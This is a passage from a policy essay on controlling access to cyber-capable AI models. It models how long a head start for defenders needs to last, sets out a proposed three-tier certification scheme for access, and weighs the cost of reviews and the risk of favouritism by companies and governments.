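| Opportunistic attackers | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

Publication helps defenders more than the best-equipped attackers, but it helps amateurs most. Whether it does more good than harm therefore depends on how much damage amateurs can do with the model and how much of that damage would be irreversible. The rates are assumed rather than measured, and in Commey's simulations each of four policies, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted release, came out best under some assumptions.

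The same model can be used to judge a head start for defenders, such as the one Project Glasswing provided. The head start works only if the selected defenders finish their repairs before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at an average rate of μ times a year and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of success is:

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

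Suppose repairs take three months on average, so μ is 4, and attackers find substitutes at Commey's baseline rate. A head start of two months, about the time between the first Mythos Preview access and the launch of Fable 5, would succeed 45% of the time. Six months would raise this to 74%. No head start would succeed more than 81% of the time, because some attackers would find a substitute before the repairs were finished. Fable 5's filters probably gave defenders some extra time, which they would not have had if Anthropic had published the weights.

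### Approving each tier of access

With a hosted model, a regulator can approve an ability in stages instead of allowing it for everyone or banning it. It could approve release to 50 vetted organisations, review the misuse reports, and then decide whether to extend access to 200. At each stage it would be judging a finished model, together with the filters and identity checks that its users would face. The two decisions of late June 2026 worked roughly like this, with US institutions regaining Mythos 5 first and the public regaining Fable 5 a few days later, although officials published no criteria for either decision.

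Toh and Jain propose a permanent version with three tiers:

- **Learning.** Anyone may use these systems, even anonymously, and developers may publish the weights.
- **Exploration.** Researchers and businesses register and identify themselves, with stricter conditions for more capable systems.
- **Frontier.** Only vetted organisations get access, the operator records what they do, and nobody publishes the weights.

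An independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, would certify each system's tier based on its capability, autonomy, field of use, purpose and safety record. The highest tier indicated by any of these would apply, so a company could not get a hacking model into the lowest tier by selling it as a tutor.

The autonomy test is particularly relevant to dormant abilities. Suppose a developer gives an exploration-tier model scaffolding that lets it work for days and act on outside systems without asking anyone. The system could then move up to the frontier tier with no change to its weights, provided the body learned of the new scaffolding.

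Approval at every step would be slow and expensive. The RDW spent more than 18 months assessing one driving system, whereas Anthropic went from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 within about five months. Even if each review took 30 days, three versions with four access stages each would take 360 days to review one after another. RANE warns that US restrictions could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals. A regulator could reduce the burden by reviewing only the abilities it has named as dangerous, such as hacking and biological weapons development. It could also accept earlier evidence when a new version changes little, though it would then rely on the company to say how much had changed.

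Letting AI companies decide who gets access is faster, but it gives them influence over other businesses. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how the two companies now help decide which security firms get the strongest tools. A firm they turn down may lose customers to one they accept, and it can't easily find out why it was turned down when the list of partners is secret.

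A government could also show favouritism if it made the decision. Conner imagines an administration that secretly gives one political party early access to a new model before an election. Published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal would help limit favouritism by both governments and companies, though the criteria would have to leave out details that attackers could use.

Access tiers also tend to favour large institutions in the country where the developer is based. When access to Mythos 5 began to return on 26 June, only US organisations could use it, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its partners abroad. GovCon Wire reported that even parts of the NSA had lost the model after the June order. A volunteer who maintains software that thousands of hospitals use may need the model more than a large bank does, but will find it harder to prove their identity,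 pay for access and keep the records a regulator would require.
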